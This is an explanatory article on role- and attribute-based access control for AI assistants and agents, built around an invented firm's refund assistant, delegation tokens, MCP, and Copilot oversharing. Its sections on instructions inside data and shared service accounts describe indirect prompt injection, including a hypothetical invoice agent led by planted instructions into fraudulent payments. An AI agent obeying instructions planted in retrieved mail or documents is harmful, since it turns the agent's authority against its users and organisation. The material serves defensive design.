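# Applying role-based and attribute-based access control to AI systems that retrieve data and take actions

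## Access control and the AI systems it is applied to

Access control determines which people and programs may read, change or use which computer resources. In role-based access control (RBAC), an organisation assigns permissions to roles, such as accountant or support clerk, and then assigns those roles to people or programs. In attribute-based access control (ABAC), the system allows or denies each request by applying rules to facts about the requester, the data, the action and the circumstances. Both methods were developed for people and for programs whose behaviour a developer had specified in advance. Organisations now apply them to systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

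An AI assistant is a system built on such a model to answer questions, often from an organisation's own data. An agent also takes actions, with limited human supervision. It does so through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model for the surrounding software to search, send mail or pay a refund.

The running example is an invented firm with 600 people in three departments, finance, HR and support, and one search index of 10,000 passages that holds text from all three. Its assistant can search the index, read customer mail and issue refunds, so it is also an agent. The user is a support clerk who needs to find the returns policy and refund customers with valid claims. Neither she nor a customer who writes to her has a legitimate reason to read salary reviews.

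### Who is asking, and what they may do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorisation, which grants access to certain information. If a clerk logs in correctly and a firm's AI assistant shows them a salary they aren't allowed to see, authorisation has failed even though authentication worked.

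*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the rest of the vocabulary. A subject asks to perform an operation (an action) on an object, which can be a file, a database record, a device or another program. The subject is usually a person, but it can also be a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, provided that a person or organisation with the necessary authority stands behind everything it does. An agent fits that description whether it acts under its own account or by delegation, in which a person lends it some authority and a record identifies both the person and the agent.

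The oldest common way to record permissions is the access control list, which is attached to an object and names the subjects that may use it. The owner decides on each entry before any request arrives, and the entry stays until somebody removes it. Hu and colleagues note that people therefore usually accumulate privileges as they move between jobs. The firm also has 6 million possible pairs of person and passage, which is too many for anyone to review.

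### Permissions through roles

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, and roles to people. Multi-user systems had used roles since the 1970s, but there was no agreed definition until *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) gave a formal one. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued against discretionary access control, in which a user who controls a file decides who else may open it. They pointed out that a company or agency usually owns the data its employees work with, and that an employee's job determines what they may do. For example, a doctor can prescribe medicine but cannot pass that power to a nurse.

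Their model has three rules: a subject can execute a transaction only if the subject has an active role, the subject is authorised for that role, and the organisation has authorised that role to execute the transaction. In this model, a transaction is a program together with the data it touches, such as a savings deposit. If the program does not already fix its data, an optional fourth rule checks whether the role may access a particular object in a particular mode, such as reading or appending.

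Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, restated the idea in sets. There are users U, roles R and permissions P, and two relations connect them: the user assignment UA, a set of pairs (user, role), and the permission assignment PA, a set of pairs (permission, role). If a permission is an action a on an object o, the definition of RBAC is then:

In role-based access control, a user may perform an action on an object if and only if the user has at least one role with permission to perform that action on that object.

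If every person in the firm holds one departmental role and every passage is open to one such role, 600 user assignments and 10,000 permission assignments replace the 6 million pairs. When the clerk moves to finance, an administrator changes one entry.

Sandhu and colleagues added sessions to this base model. In a session, a user activates some of their roles and has the combined permissions of those roles. A powerful role can stay inactive until a task requires it, and an assistant could similarly work with fewer roles than its user holds. Their more advanced models let roles inherit permissions from one another and let administrators impose constraints, such as barring anyone from holding two particular roles at once. For simplicity, Sandhu and colleagues assumed that users were human, but they noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". According to NIST's history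 of the model, the American standards bodies adopted a later version as INCITS 359 in 2004.

A known weakness of roles is that they describe a person's position and little else. One example is the rule that nobody may approve a payment they initiated. Ferraiolo and Kuhn observed that a system can enforce a crude version with roles alone, by never letting the same person be both an initiator and an approver. The more flexible version, which lets one person do both jobs but never for the same payment, needs the user's identity as well as the role. Conditions such as place, time or recent training are also hard to express as roles. An organisation can create one role for each combination of conditions, but the result is what is usually called "role explosion", the term Hu and colleagues use. In the firm, four refund limits, three sales regions and two shifts would already require 24 roles for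 a single job.

### Permissions through attributes

ABAC does not require access to be granted through roles. Route Fifty (2013), a publication for US state and local government officials, traced the first outline of ABAC to 2003 and XACML, a policy language from the standards consortium OASIS. For the next decade, vendors built and sold ABAC products without a common definition. Under the definition in NIST's 2014 guide, the system grants or denies a request based on attributes of the subject and object, environment conditions, and policies written in terms of these attributes and conditions. An attribute is a name with a value, such as department = support. Environment conditions are facts independent of the subject and object, such as the time of day or the current threat level.

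Written as mathematics, a policy is a function with a yes-or-no result:

permit(s, o, a, e) = true or false,

where s stands for the attributes of the requester, o for those of the object, a for the action and its details, and e for the environment. For the firm's refunds the function might return true when the requester's department is support, the action is a refund, the amount lies within the requester's limit, and the request falls in working hours. One rule of this kind does the work of the 24 roles.

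Sources differ on whether an action has attributes of its own. Hu and colleagues treat an operation as one of a fixed set of values, such as read or delete, while XACML includes attributes of the action. XACML's approach is more practical for agents because a policy may need to treat a refund of 20 euros differently from one of 20,000 euros, even though both are the same operation.

Access lists and RBAC are special cases of the same function. A rule that checks only the requester's identity gives an access list, and one that checks only whether any of the requester's roles carries the permission gives RBAC. An organisation can therefore start with roles and add conditions where roles are not enough. Hu and colleagues stress another advantage, which is that a rule can cover users nobody anticipated when it was written. Their example is a rule that lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology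 department view the records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins next year gets access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, without anyone editing the rule or the files.

Attribute-based access control requires someone to maintain the attributes. The system cannot apply a rule about departments to a passage that has no department label, and a wrong label leads to a wrong decision even when the system applies the rule correctly. Accountability may also suffer, because a system that decides on attributes alone may keep no record of who made a request. Hu and colleagues therefore call for a record that ties every access to an identified user.

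Relationship-based access control, a third family, grants or denies access based on stored relationships between subject and object. For example, Alice may edit the budget because a record names her as its editor. Google described a company-wide system of this kind, Zanzibar, in 2019.

### Deciding, enforcing, and granting little

In any access control model, two components handle each request. The decision point evaluates the rules and returns permit or deny. The enforcement point stands in front of the protected object and allows or blocks the request accordingly. Hu and colleagues add an information point, which fetches the attributes the decision point needs, and an administration point, where people write and test the policies. An organisation can keep its rules in one place by running one central decision point for many enforcement points.

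Software for agents already separates deciding on access from enforcing the decision. *AgentGuard* (2026) presents an ABAC system for tool calls in which a client, added to the agent's program with about ten lines of code, intercepts each call, sends its context to a server and enforces the server's decision. The server can base its decision on fixed rules, a language model's assessment or a human reviewer, but only the fixed rules always give the same result for the same input.

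Saltzer and Schroeder set out two older principles for where such checks should sit and how they should fail in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of their survey. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. If the firm checks access to its refund tool but also gives the assistant a general connection to the payments database, the check on the tool controls very little. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes somebody to lose access and complain, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in and can go unnoticed for years.

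The same pages contain the classic wording of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Under this principle, the firm's assistant should not have access to all 10,000 passages when the clerk needs only those about support.

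### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can access, but it doesn't determine on whose behalf the program uses that access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this led to a loss of data at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

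Although no component had malfunctioned, Hardy found a fault in the compiler's authority, which came from both the customer who started it and its own licence. The compiler should have used only the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use. The obvious patches were inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the next sensitive file, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

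His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have had a token for it.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can lead to use it on their behalf. The firm's assistant is an obvious candidate because it can issue refunds and it reads mail from customers, who cannot issue them.

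### The path of one request

Most assistants that answer from an organisation's documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages in a database and gives them to the model before it answers. Researchers at Facebook introduced the method in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into building the database, retrieving passages and generating the answer.

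Before any question arrives, software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way, finds the nearest passages, and often re-ranks them with a second, finer model. It keeps the best few, and the generator combines them with the question into one prompt, the text sent to the language model.

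Suppose the clerk asks the assistant whether a customer's complaint about a late delivery justifies a refund, and tells it to pay if so. Her request passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Check that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing (earlier) | Software stores passages and their embeddings | Record with each passage who may read it |
| Question | The clerk signs in and types | Confirm her identity and her right to use the assistant |
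| Search | The retriever looks for passages on late deliveries | Search only what she may read, or remove forbidden results |
| Prompt | Software joins question and passages | Withhold any passage that fails a last check |
| Tool call | The model requests the customer's mail, then a refund | Permit, deny or ask a person, before the tool runs |
| Tool | The mail or payment system receives the call | Apply that system's own permissions |
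| Tool result | The output returns to the model's context | Remove fields she may not see |
| Answer | The assistant replies to the clerk | Inspect the text before she receives it |

The table has no row for the model itself because no rule can allow the model to use one sentence for this clerk but not another while it is processing a prompt. Enforcing those limits therefore depends on the controls applied before and after the model runs.

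### Instructions inside data

The customer's mail in that example can carry instructions as well as facts. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker with no direct access to an application can influence it by placing instructions in material it is likely to retrieve. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the system reads third-party content, such as an e-mail, web page or shared document, and may follow instructions in it as if its own user had given them. The effects they described include data theft and control over whether and how the application calls other software. Known incidents and defences belong to a later stage of the work, but the possibility of such an attack affects every design choice before it.

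In ordinary software, the equivalent problem is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field that should hold only data. Developers can dependably prevent it with parameterised queries, which send commands and data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they process instructions and data as one stream of text and predict the next piece of it. Training and special markings can make a model less likely to obey instructions in the wrong place, but the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike Hardy's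 compiler, which could be rebuilt around capabilities.

Researchers measure the separation between instructions and data by degree. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The evaluators insert an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into either the part of the prompt meant for instructions or the part meant for data. A model scores well if it carries out the probe in the first position and does not carry it out in the second. These scores can be used to compare models, but they cannot replace access permissions, because an attacker can choose the text and try again.

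Agents also break the 1992 RBAC model's assumption that transactions are fixed in advance. Ferraiolo and Kuhn bound each program to its data at design time, so that an organisation could certify a transaction once and then control only who ran it. An agent has no fixed list of transactions, because the model chooses tools and their inputs as it works, partly based on what it has just read. A firm can give an agent separate permissions to read mail and issue refunds and still have no rule about a refund justified only by a sentence in a stranger's e-mail. Sandhu and colleagues left control over sequences of operations to mechanisms added on top of RBAC. That gap was tolerable for purchase orders, but most of an agent's work consists of such sequences.

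Language models also disclose data differently from conventional programs. A conventional program that reads a confidential record to compute a total prints only the total, because a developer wrote it that way. A language model may quote, paraphrase or summarise anything in its context, and a filter that looks for the original wording can miss a paraphrase. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related problem, confinement, which is how to let a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. They reported that computer systems able to keep control of information after its release were rare and incomplete. One early system, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and gave the output the highest of those classifications. Under that rule, an answer drawn from nine public passages and one salary review is as confidential as the salary review,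 and the clerk should not receive it.

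## Choosing whose permissions the assistant uses

When the assistant searches the index or requests a refund from the payment system, the system that receives the request must check somebody's permissions. The firm has four options. It can give the assistant a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and let several programs share it. It can let the assistant log in as the clerk. It can create a separate identity and role for the assistant. Or it can let the clerk delegate to the assistant, and allow only what both the clerk and the assistant are permitted to do.

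Suppose the clerk may read 250 of the 10,000 passages. The assistant also serves finance and HR, so its role covers 3,000 passages, and the clerk may read 200 of those. The table shows what the assistant can retrieve for one of her questions under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Passages within reach | Passages she may not read | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 3,000 | 2,800 | The shared account |
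| The clerk's own credentials | 250 | 0 | The clerk |
| The assistant's own identity | 3,000 | 2,800 | The assistant |
| Delegation, only what both may do | 200 | 0 | The clerk and the assistant |

### A shared service account

A shared account is the quickest arrangement to build. The developer stores one credential, every connection uses it, and nobody has to change anything when a clerk joins or leaves. But the index receives every request from the same account, whether the clerk or the head of HR is asking, so any of the 2,800 passages closed to the clerk can end up in her prompt. The developer can filter them out in the assistant's own code, but that code is then the firm's only enforcement point, and a bug in it can expose everything the account can read.

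A shared account also makes misuse hard to trace. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a design guide from an industry project, describes a hypothetical invoice agent with wide access to financial systems. The agent follows an attacker's instructions, alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments, but the log shows only a shared technical account.

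The Coalition for Secure AI still accepts narrow service accounts for simple, low-risk uses such as answering common questions. If the firm's assistant could read only the returns policy, which is public, a shared account would do no harm.

### The user's own credentials

If the assistant logs in as the clerk, every system applies the permissions she already has. She can reach only the 250 passages open to her, and nobody needs to configure a new role. But the assistant can also do everything else she can. She may have asked only about a late delivery, but the same login could let the assistant change her bank details in the payroll system. It also inherits any access she was given by mistake.

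In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, calls this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its members described private equity firms whose assistants used partners' credentials to open documents and mail during merger work, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are practitioners' reports, not survey results, so they don't show how common the practice is. In each case the logs recorded the agent's actions as the person's. After a bad refund, a firm with such logs could not tell from them whether the clerk or the assistant had issued it.

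Letting an agent use the clerk's credentials also weakens the protection of her account. Rate limits and tools that look for unusual activity are designed for credentials that each belong to one person with fairly steady habits. When an agent makes thousands of requests an hour with her login, a thief who steals it is harder to spot.

Some employees give an agent their authority without sharing a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that an agent on an employee's computer can impersonate the employee if it runs under the same local account. The post suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files and commands they can use. Agents that work by clicking through web pages cause a similar problem. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that these agents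 bypass the controls on interfaces built for programs, and that a website can hardly tell their clicks from the user's.

### An identity for the assistant

The NIST post, the Coalition and the OpenID Foundation all recommend that an agent have its own identity, and the OpenID Foundation calls this its most important recommendation. The firm would register the assistant in the directory that holds its staff accounts, with an owner, a version and a role. The firm could then see what the assistant did, and could restrict it or switch it off without locking the clerk out of her work.

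But a separate identity does not solve the disclosure problem. The assistant serves three departments, so its role must cover what all three need, and the clerk can still reach the 2,800 passages through it. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, since someone without access to the salary reviews can query a program that has it. The firm could reduce the excess access by building one assistant per department, each with a narrower role, but people within a department also differ in what they may read.

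### Only what both may do

Under delegation, the firm can require that a request pass the rules for the clerk and the rules for the assistant. With the permit function from the definition of attribute-based access control, the condition is:

permit(clerk, o, a, e) and permit(assistant, o, a, e).

The assistant can use only the intersection of the clerk's permissions and its own, so it can read only the 200 passages both may read, and the lower of their two refund limits applies. The Coalition's invoice example works this way. The payment system accepts a request only if the agent has the invoice-agent role and the user is an accounts-payable analyst. The same rule caps the payment at 5,000, requires an approved supplier and checks a risk score.

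The clerk is allowed to read 50 passages that the assistant is not, so the assistant will fail to find a document that she can open herself. Some of these gaps are deliberate, but others will look like faults, and an administrator who responds to each complaint by widening the assistant's role will gradually undo the restriction. The firm must also maintain two sets of permissions, and every connected system must be able to check both. The typical failure is that a system checks only one. If the index checks only the assistant's role, the 2,800 passages become retrievable again, even if the log correctly names both parties.

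An agent with two kinds of authority can fail in a subtler way. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes an agent's own rights, which it holds no matter who is using it, from delegated rights, which it uses on someone else's behalf. Hardy's compiler could not distinguish between the two. If the assistant's software retries a refused request under the assistant's own account, the clerk's limits no longer apply. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore set which authority each tool call uses, so that no text in the prompt can change it.

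The intersection also can't stop every misuse. The clerk and the assistant are both allowed to issue refunds, so an instruction hidden in a customer's mail could still lead to a refund within their limits. The intersection does prevent that instruction from getting the assistant to access payroll, because the assistant has no permissions there.

### Several readers, or none

All of this assumes that the person who asks is the only one who reads the answer. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries but other members of the channel are not, so an agent that acts only on the officer's permissions can disclose salaries to everyone there. OAuth, the usual standard for delegation, was designed for one person at a time and has no standard way to find the permissions that all members share.

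The firm can extend the intersection to everybody who will see the answer. With n readers, the assistant may use

P(assistant) ∩ P(reader 1) ∩ … ∩ P(reader n),

where P stands for the set of passages each may read. If the clerk shares a channel with an accountant who may read only 60 of her 200 passages, the assistant can draw on 60. Each further reader can only leave that number unchanged or reduce it, so in a large channel the assistant may have little left to say. It could reply to the clerk privately instead and use all 200. The firm must also decide what happens when somebody joins the channel next month and scrolls back through old answers. South suggests attribute-based rules for such cases but expects any implementation to be complicated.

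Actions need a different test. If the clerk asks for a refund in the channel, the payment system should check her authority and the assistant's, but not the accountant's, because the accountant did not request the refund.

Unattended jobs have no user present to delegate permissions. South's example is an agent that arranges equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee over days or weeks. A token from one person's login session will expire long before the work is done. Storing a longer-lived token would let the agent keep acting as that person at night, on holidays and perhaps after they change jobs. South instead argues for giving the agent its own durable identity.

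Suppose the firm runs a nightly job that reads new complaints and prepares refunds. The job's identity could have permission to read the support mailbox and write proposals, but not to pay. In the morning the clerk approves the proposals she agrees with, and each payment goes through under both her authority and the assistant's. The Coalition's invoice agent goes further and pays small invoices automatically, within strict limits.

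When a running job needs a person's decision, the agent can use the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard to send an approval request to that person's own device and continue with other work until the answer arrives. The request can describe the action, which helps someone who last thought about the task several days ago. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. It compares this to attacks that send login prompts until the victim accepts one.

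A durable identity is also valuable to steal because it works across several systems for a long time. South proposes limiting the number of operations a credential allows as well as its lifetime. An agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes, so even a short-lived credential might be limited to 30 refunds, for example.

### How a token names both the user and the agent

OAuth lets a program obtain limited access to a person's account without learning the password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. A related standard, OpenID Connect, handles the person's sign-in. In the firm, delegation for a refund could work as follows:

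1. The clerk signs in through the firm's identity provider, the server that holds staff accounts.
2. The assistant proves its own identity to the authorisation server. One standard for this, SPIFFE, gives a running program a short-lived cryptographic identity, so that nobody has to store a permanent password for it.
3. The clerk approves a set of permissions, or an administrator's policy does so for everyone in her role. The server issues a token for those permissions.
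4. Before the assistant calls the payment system, it returns that token to the server and asks for a narrower one. The standard for this step is token exchange, RFC 8693.
5. The payment system checks that the new token is genuine, current and meant for it. It then applies its rules to both the clerk and the assistant.

The new token is usually a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named statements called claims. For one refund, it might contain:

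| Claim | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| sub (subject) | The clerk, who delegated the authority |
| act (actor) | The assistant, which is using it |
| aud (audience) | The payment system |
| scope | May issue refunds |
| authorization_details | One refund of up to 20 euros on one order |
| exp (expiry) | Five minutes after issue |

When the token includes both a subject claim and an actor claim, it represents delegation, and the payment system can limit the request to what both the clerk and the assistant are allowed to do and record who did what. If it had only the subject claim, the system would treat the request as the clerk's own, which is impersonation. The detailed permissions come from an extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), because an ordinary scope such as "may issue refunds" can't specify an amount or an order number.

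The audience claim confines a token to one recipient, so the HR system will refuse a token stolen from the payment system. The expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful and how long access continues after the firm withdraws it. The OpenID Foundation advises that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes, but its members have found tokens with four-month lifetimes stored for agents in production.

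Long-lived credentials are common because they are convenient. According to the NIST post, the fastest way to get a prototype running is often to give the agent a permanent API key, a fixed secret string that a service accepts from any program. Such a key usually gives access to the whole service and does not prove who is using it. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent or an intruder may find them.

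Most access tokens share part of this weakness. They are bearer tokens, so a service accepts them from whoever presents them. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key and requires the sender to prove that it holds the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This doesn't protect against an agent that an attacker has misled, because the agent holds the key and presents the token itself.

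Short token lifetimes also have a drawback. An hour-long task will outlast a five-minute token, so the assistant needs a way to renew it, and whatever the assistant uses for renewal becomes a more valuable target for attackers than the token itself.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. A program called an MCP server describes each tool to the agent and passes on the agent's requests. According to South, the original design had no authentication, and the protocol's developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the OAuth standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also describes OAuth as the protocol's main method for authorising agents.

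The version of MCP that South described requires a protection called Proof Key for Code Exchange. At the end of the sign-in, the authorisation server sends the program a temporary code to exchange for a token. The protection ensures that only the program that started the sign-in can use the code, even if somebody else intercepts it. The specification also recommends that MCP servers leave decisions about identity and access to a separate authorisation server, which lets a firm govern all its tools from the system that already manages staff logins.

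This covers only the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server. The server must still log in to the mail or payment system behind it, and in October 2025 developers often wrote their own code for that step. If the firm's MCP server checks a token that names the clerk and the assistant, but then calls the payment system with a single powerful account, the firm is again using a shared service account, now between the server and the payment system, where it is less likely to be noticed. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore says that servers should forward only a narrower token issued on the user's behalf, never the token they received.

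South found another weakness in how MCP identified programs. The protocol had relied on dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. This made new software easy to connect, but it also produced large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or company. One proposed replacement has each program publish a description of itself at a web address, which the server can fetch and check. South considers even this insufficient to identify a particular agent.

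An MCP server can also ask the user for more information during a task, a feature called elicitation. This is useful when a request is ambiguous, but a server could also use it to ask for a password. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information. South describes an extension that instead sends the user to a trusted web page, so the secret never passes through the agent's software.

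### Chains of agents

The clerk's assistant might ask a delivery company's agent where a parcel is, and that agent might ask another at a warehouse. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person through a personal agent and a specialised agent to an outside service's agent. Existing token formats don't record this chain cleanly, so the request that reaches the last service may identify only "Agent D" as the sender. That service then can't check the permissions of the person who started the chain.

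Permissions can also accumulate along a chain of agents. If one agent has access to mail and another to the financial systems, a third agent that can impersonate both has access to everything they can reach. Chains can also bypass separation of duties. If one agent initiates a payment and another approves it, both may be acting for the same clerk. A payment system that compares only the agents' names will count them as two parties, so it has to compare the people named as subjects.

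The main remedy is to narrow the permissions at every step, so that each agent passes on no more than it received and preferably less. South compares two ways to do this. With token exchange, each agent asks a central authorisation server for a narrower token. The organisation keeps its policy in one place and can withdraw access fairly easily, but each agent has to wait for the server. With the Macaroons and Biscuits token formats, an agent can restrict a token itself and pass it on without contacting a server. As with Hardy's capabilities, whoever holds the token can use the access it grants. These formats suit fast, loosely connected networks of agents, but a user can't immediately withdraw access from every copy of a token.

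The Coalition for Secure AI says that when an organisation revokes one delegation, everything further down the chain should become invalid too. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved, but the Coalition's advice is realistic where one organisation runs the whole chain and every system in it monitors for revocation notices. For outside agents, the Coalition asks only that an organisation limit the scope and lifetime of what it delegates.

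Identity is also harder to establish between organisations. SPIFFE can confirm the identity of the firm's assistant because the firm controls the computers it runs on. The delivery company can't inspect those computers, so it has to trust the firm or a third party to identify the assistant. South concludes that present methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user waits, but fall short when agents work unattended or across organisations. The firm's assistant fits the first description until it contacts the delivery company.

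### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began a project on these problems with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which it published on 5 February 2026 and opened to comment until 2 April. The paper describes the planned project and lists questions for readers about identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection. Some are practical, such as how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. Others have no agreed answer, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when deploying it, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources.

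The paper proposes building on existing standards, including MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. It also includes SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems and could do the same for agents, and Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that represents users, objects and policies in one graph and has built-in delegation. The planned result is a practice guide with working examples. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

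The August post, which draws on those comments, argues that early users of agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate, and that organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and a single recipient. It is more tentative about chains of agents, pointing to specifications still in development, such as Transaction Tokens, which would carry an authorisation's context from one agent to the next.

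On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of IR 8587, its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which apply to identity and access tokens generally. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October.

The project's initial phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which matters to the firm because these would include many of the agents that write to a customer-service assistant. The project also leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, and therefore the firm's search index, which contains 2,800 passages the clerk may not read. A token can show that a request comes from the clerk through the assistant, but the index can enforce the clerk's permissions only if it also has a correct record of who may read each passage.

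## Correcting over-broad permissions before connecting data

An accurate record of who may read each passage can still allow too much access. Suppose an HR manager saved a salary workbook to a site open to all staff, and 20 of the 200 passages that both the clerk and the assistant may read come from it. Delegation does not keep those passages from the clerk, because the index checks her permissions and they include the workbook. The firm's permissions are over-broad, meaning that somebody granted more access than the holder's work needs. Microsoft calls the result oversharing.

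### Why an obedient assistant can still expose data

The clerk could have opened the workbook at any time in the past five years, but she never did because she didn't know it existed. To find it, she would have had to guess its name or click through hundreds of folders. Keyword search made this easier, but she still needed a word that appears in the file. With embedding search, she doesn't need a matching word. If she asks the assistant how pay rises work, the retriever looks for passages with a similar meaning and may return a note about her colleagues' raises, whatever the file is called.

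*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft's assistant to help write her quarterly goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job is ending. The sketch is fiction, but Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury gave no count, but he argues convincingly that the designers of permission systems assumed curious people would give up if finding information took enough effort, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

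The assistant in the sketch, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case. It answers questions using an organisation's mail, chats and files. Many of the files are stored in SharePoint, a file-sharing system divided into sites. Microsoft says Copilot shows people only data they already have permission to view.

*Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, attributes most internal oversharing to configuration rather than malice. Common causes include sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to everyone, and broken inheritance. A file normally takes its permissions from its folder and site, but once somebody sets separate permissions on it, restricting the site may leave the file open. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft also noted that employees upload files without checking who can see the folder,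 and that some prefer sharing with a large group to naming individuals. None of this causes an error message, and people rarely complain about having too much access.

### Reviewing the sources

The firm can correct most of this before the assistant reads anything:

1. List every source the assistant will search, including shared mailboxes and personal drives.
2. Find the items that are open to everyone, whether directly, through a group or through an old link.
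3. Rank them by how sensitive they are and how many people can reach them.
4. Name an owner for each source, who knows which people need it.
5. Have the owner remove the excess access, or exclude the source.
6. Build the index.

For the second step, an administrator needs to know what each report covers. In its current guidance on preparing SharePoint for Copilot, Microsoft recommends a baseline report of existing permissions alongside reports of recent sharing. One recent-sharing report lists the top 100 sites where somebody shared content with the entire organisation in the past 28 days. That would include a mistake made last week but not the salary workbook, which has been open for five years. The baseline report covers such older permissions.

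A group called "project readers" may contain another group that contains all 600 employees, so the number of names on a site's access list is a poor guide to how many people can open it. Minasyan describes a SharePoint report that removes duplicates across groups and gives the true number. A Microsoft employee explained, in a June 2025 discussion on an event page posted by Sarah Gilbert, that Copilot can immediately return content open to everyone in the organisation, but returns a file shared by link only to people who have opened the link. An old link that nobody uses is therefore a smaller immediate risk than an all-staff group, although anyone who finds it can still open the file.

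Microsoft ranks sites by warning signs such as broad links, large audiences, broken inheritance, missing labels and missing owners. It treats a site as high-risk when several occur together, such as when sensitive data is behind a link that works for anyone or a public site has no owner. In the firm, the salary workbook would rank near the top. The returns policy is also open to everyone, as it should be.

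An administrator can see that 600 people have access to a folder but usually can't tell whether they need it, so the review depends on the folder's owners. In an earlier version of its guidance, Microsoft put finding site owners ahead of cleaning up unused sites, and suggested looking for sites with fewer than two owners. The owners then confirm whether each inactive site is still needed and review access to the rest. If nobody will take responsibility for a source, the firm has a good reason to leave it out of the index.

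Indexing comes last because an index holds copies. If the firm indexes the workbook and then corrects its permissions, the assistant may keep returning the old copy until the software updates the index.

### What Microsoft's settings change

Some SharePoint settings change who can open an item. Others change only whether Copilot can find or use it, so an employee with the address can still open it.

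| Setting | Who can open the item | What Copilot can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower default for sharing links | Fewer people, for new links | Fewer people can get answers from newly shared items |
| Restricted Access Control | Only people in named groups who also have permission | Use it only for those people |
| Restricted Content Discovery | No change | Not find it through search |
| Restricted SharePoint Search (ends 31 January 2027) | No change | Find content mainly from approved sites |
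| Archiving a site | Nobody, until an administrator reactivates it | Not use it |
| Rule against processing a label | No change | Not use the content, but possibly cite the item |

Restricted Access Control comes closest to a real correction. Microsoft says users need both permission for the content and membership in one of up to ten named groups to open it, so old links stop working for people outside those groups. However, private and shared channels in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, have their own sites, which an administrator must restrict in addition to the team's main site. Outside participants in a shared channel are exempt from the policy.

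The restriction originally applied only when someone tried to open a file, so a person with direct permission could still see the file in search results. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would extend the policy to search results from late July.

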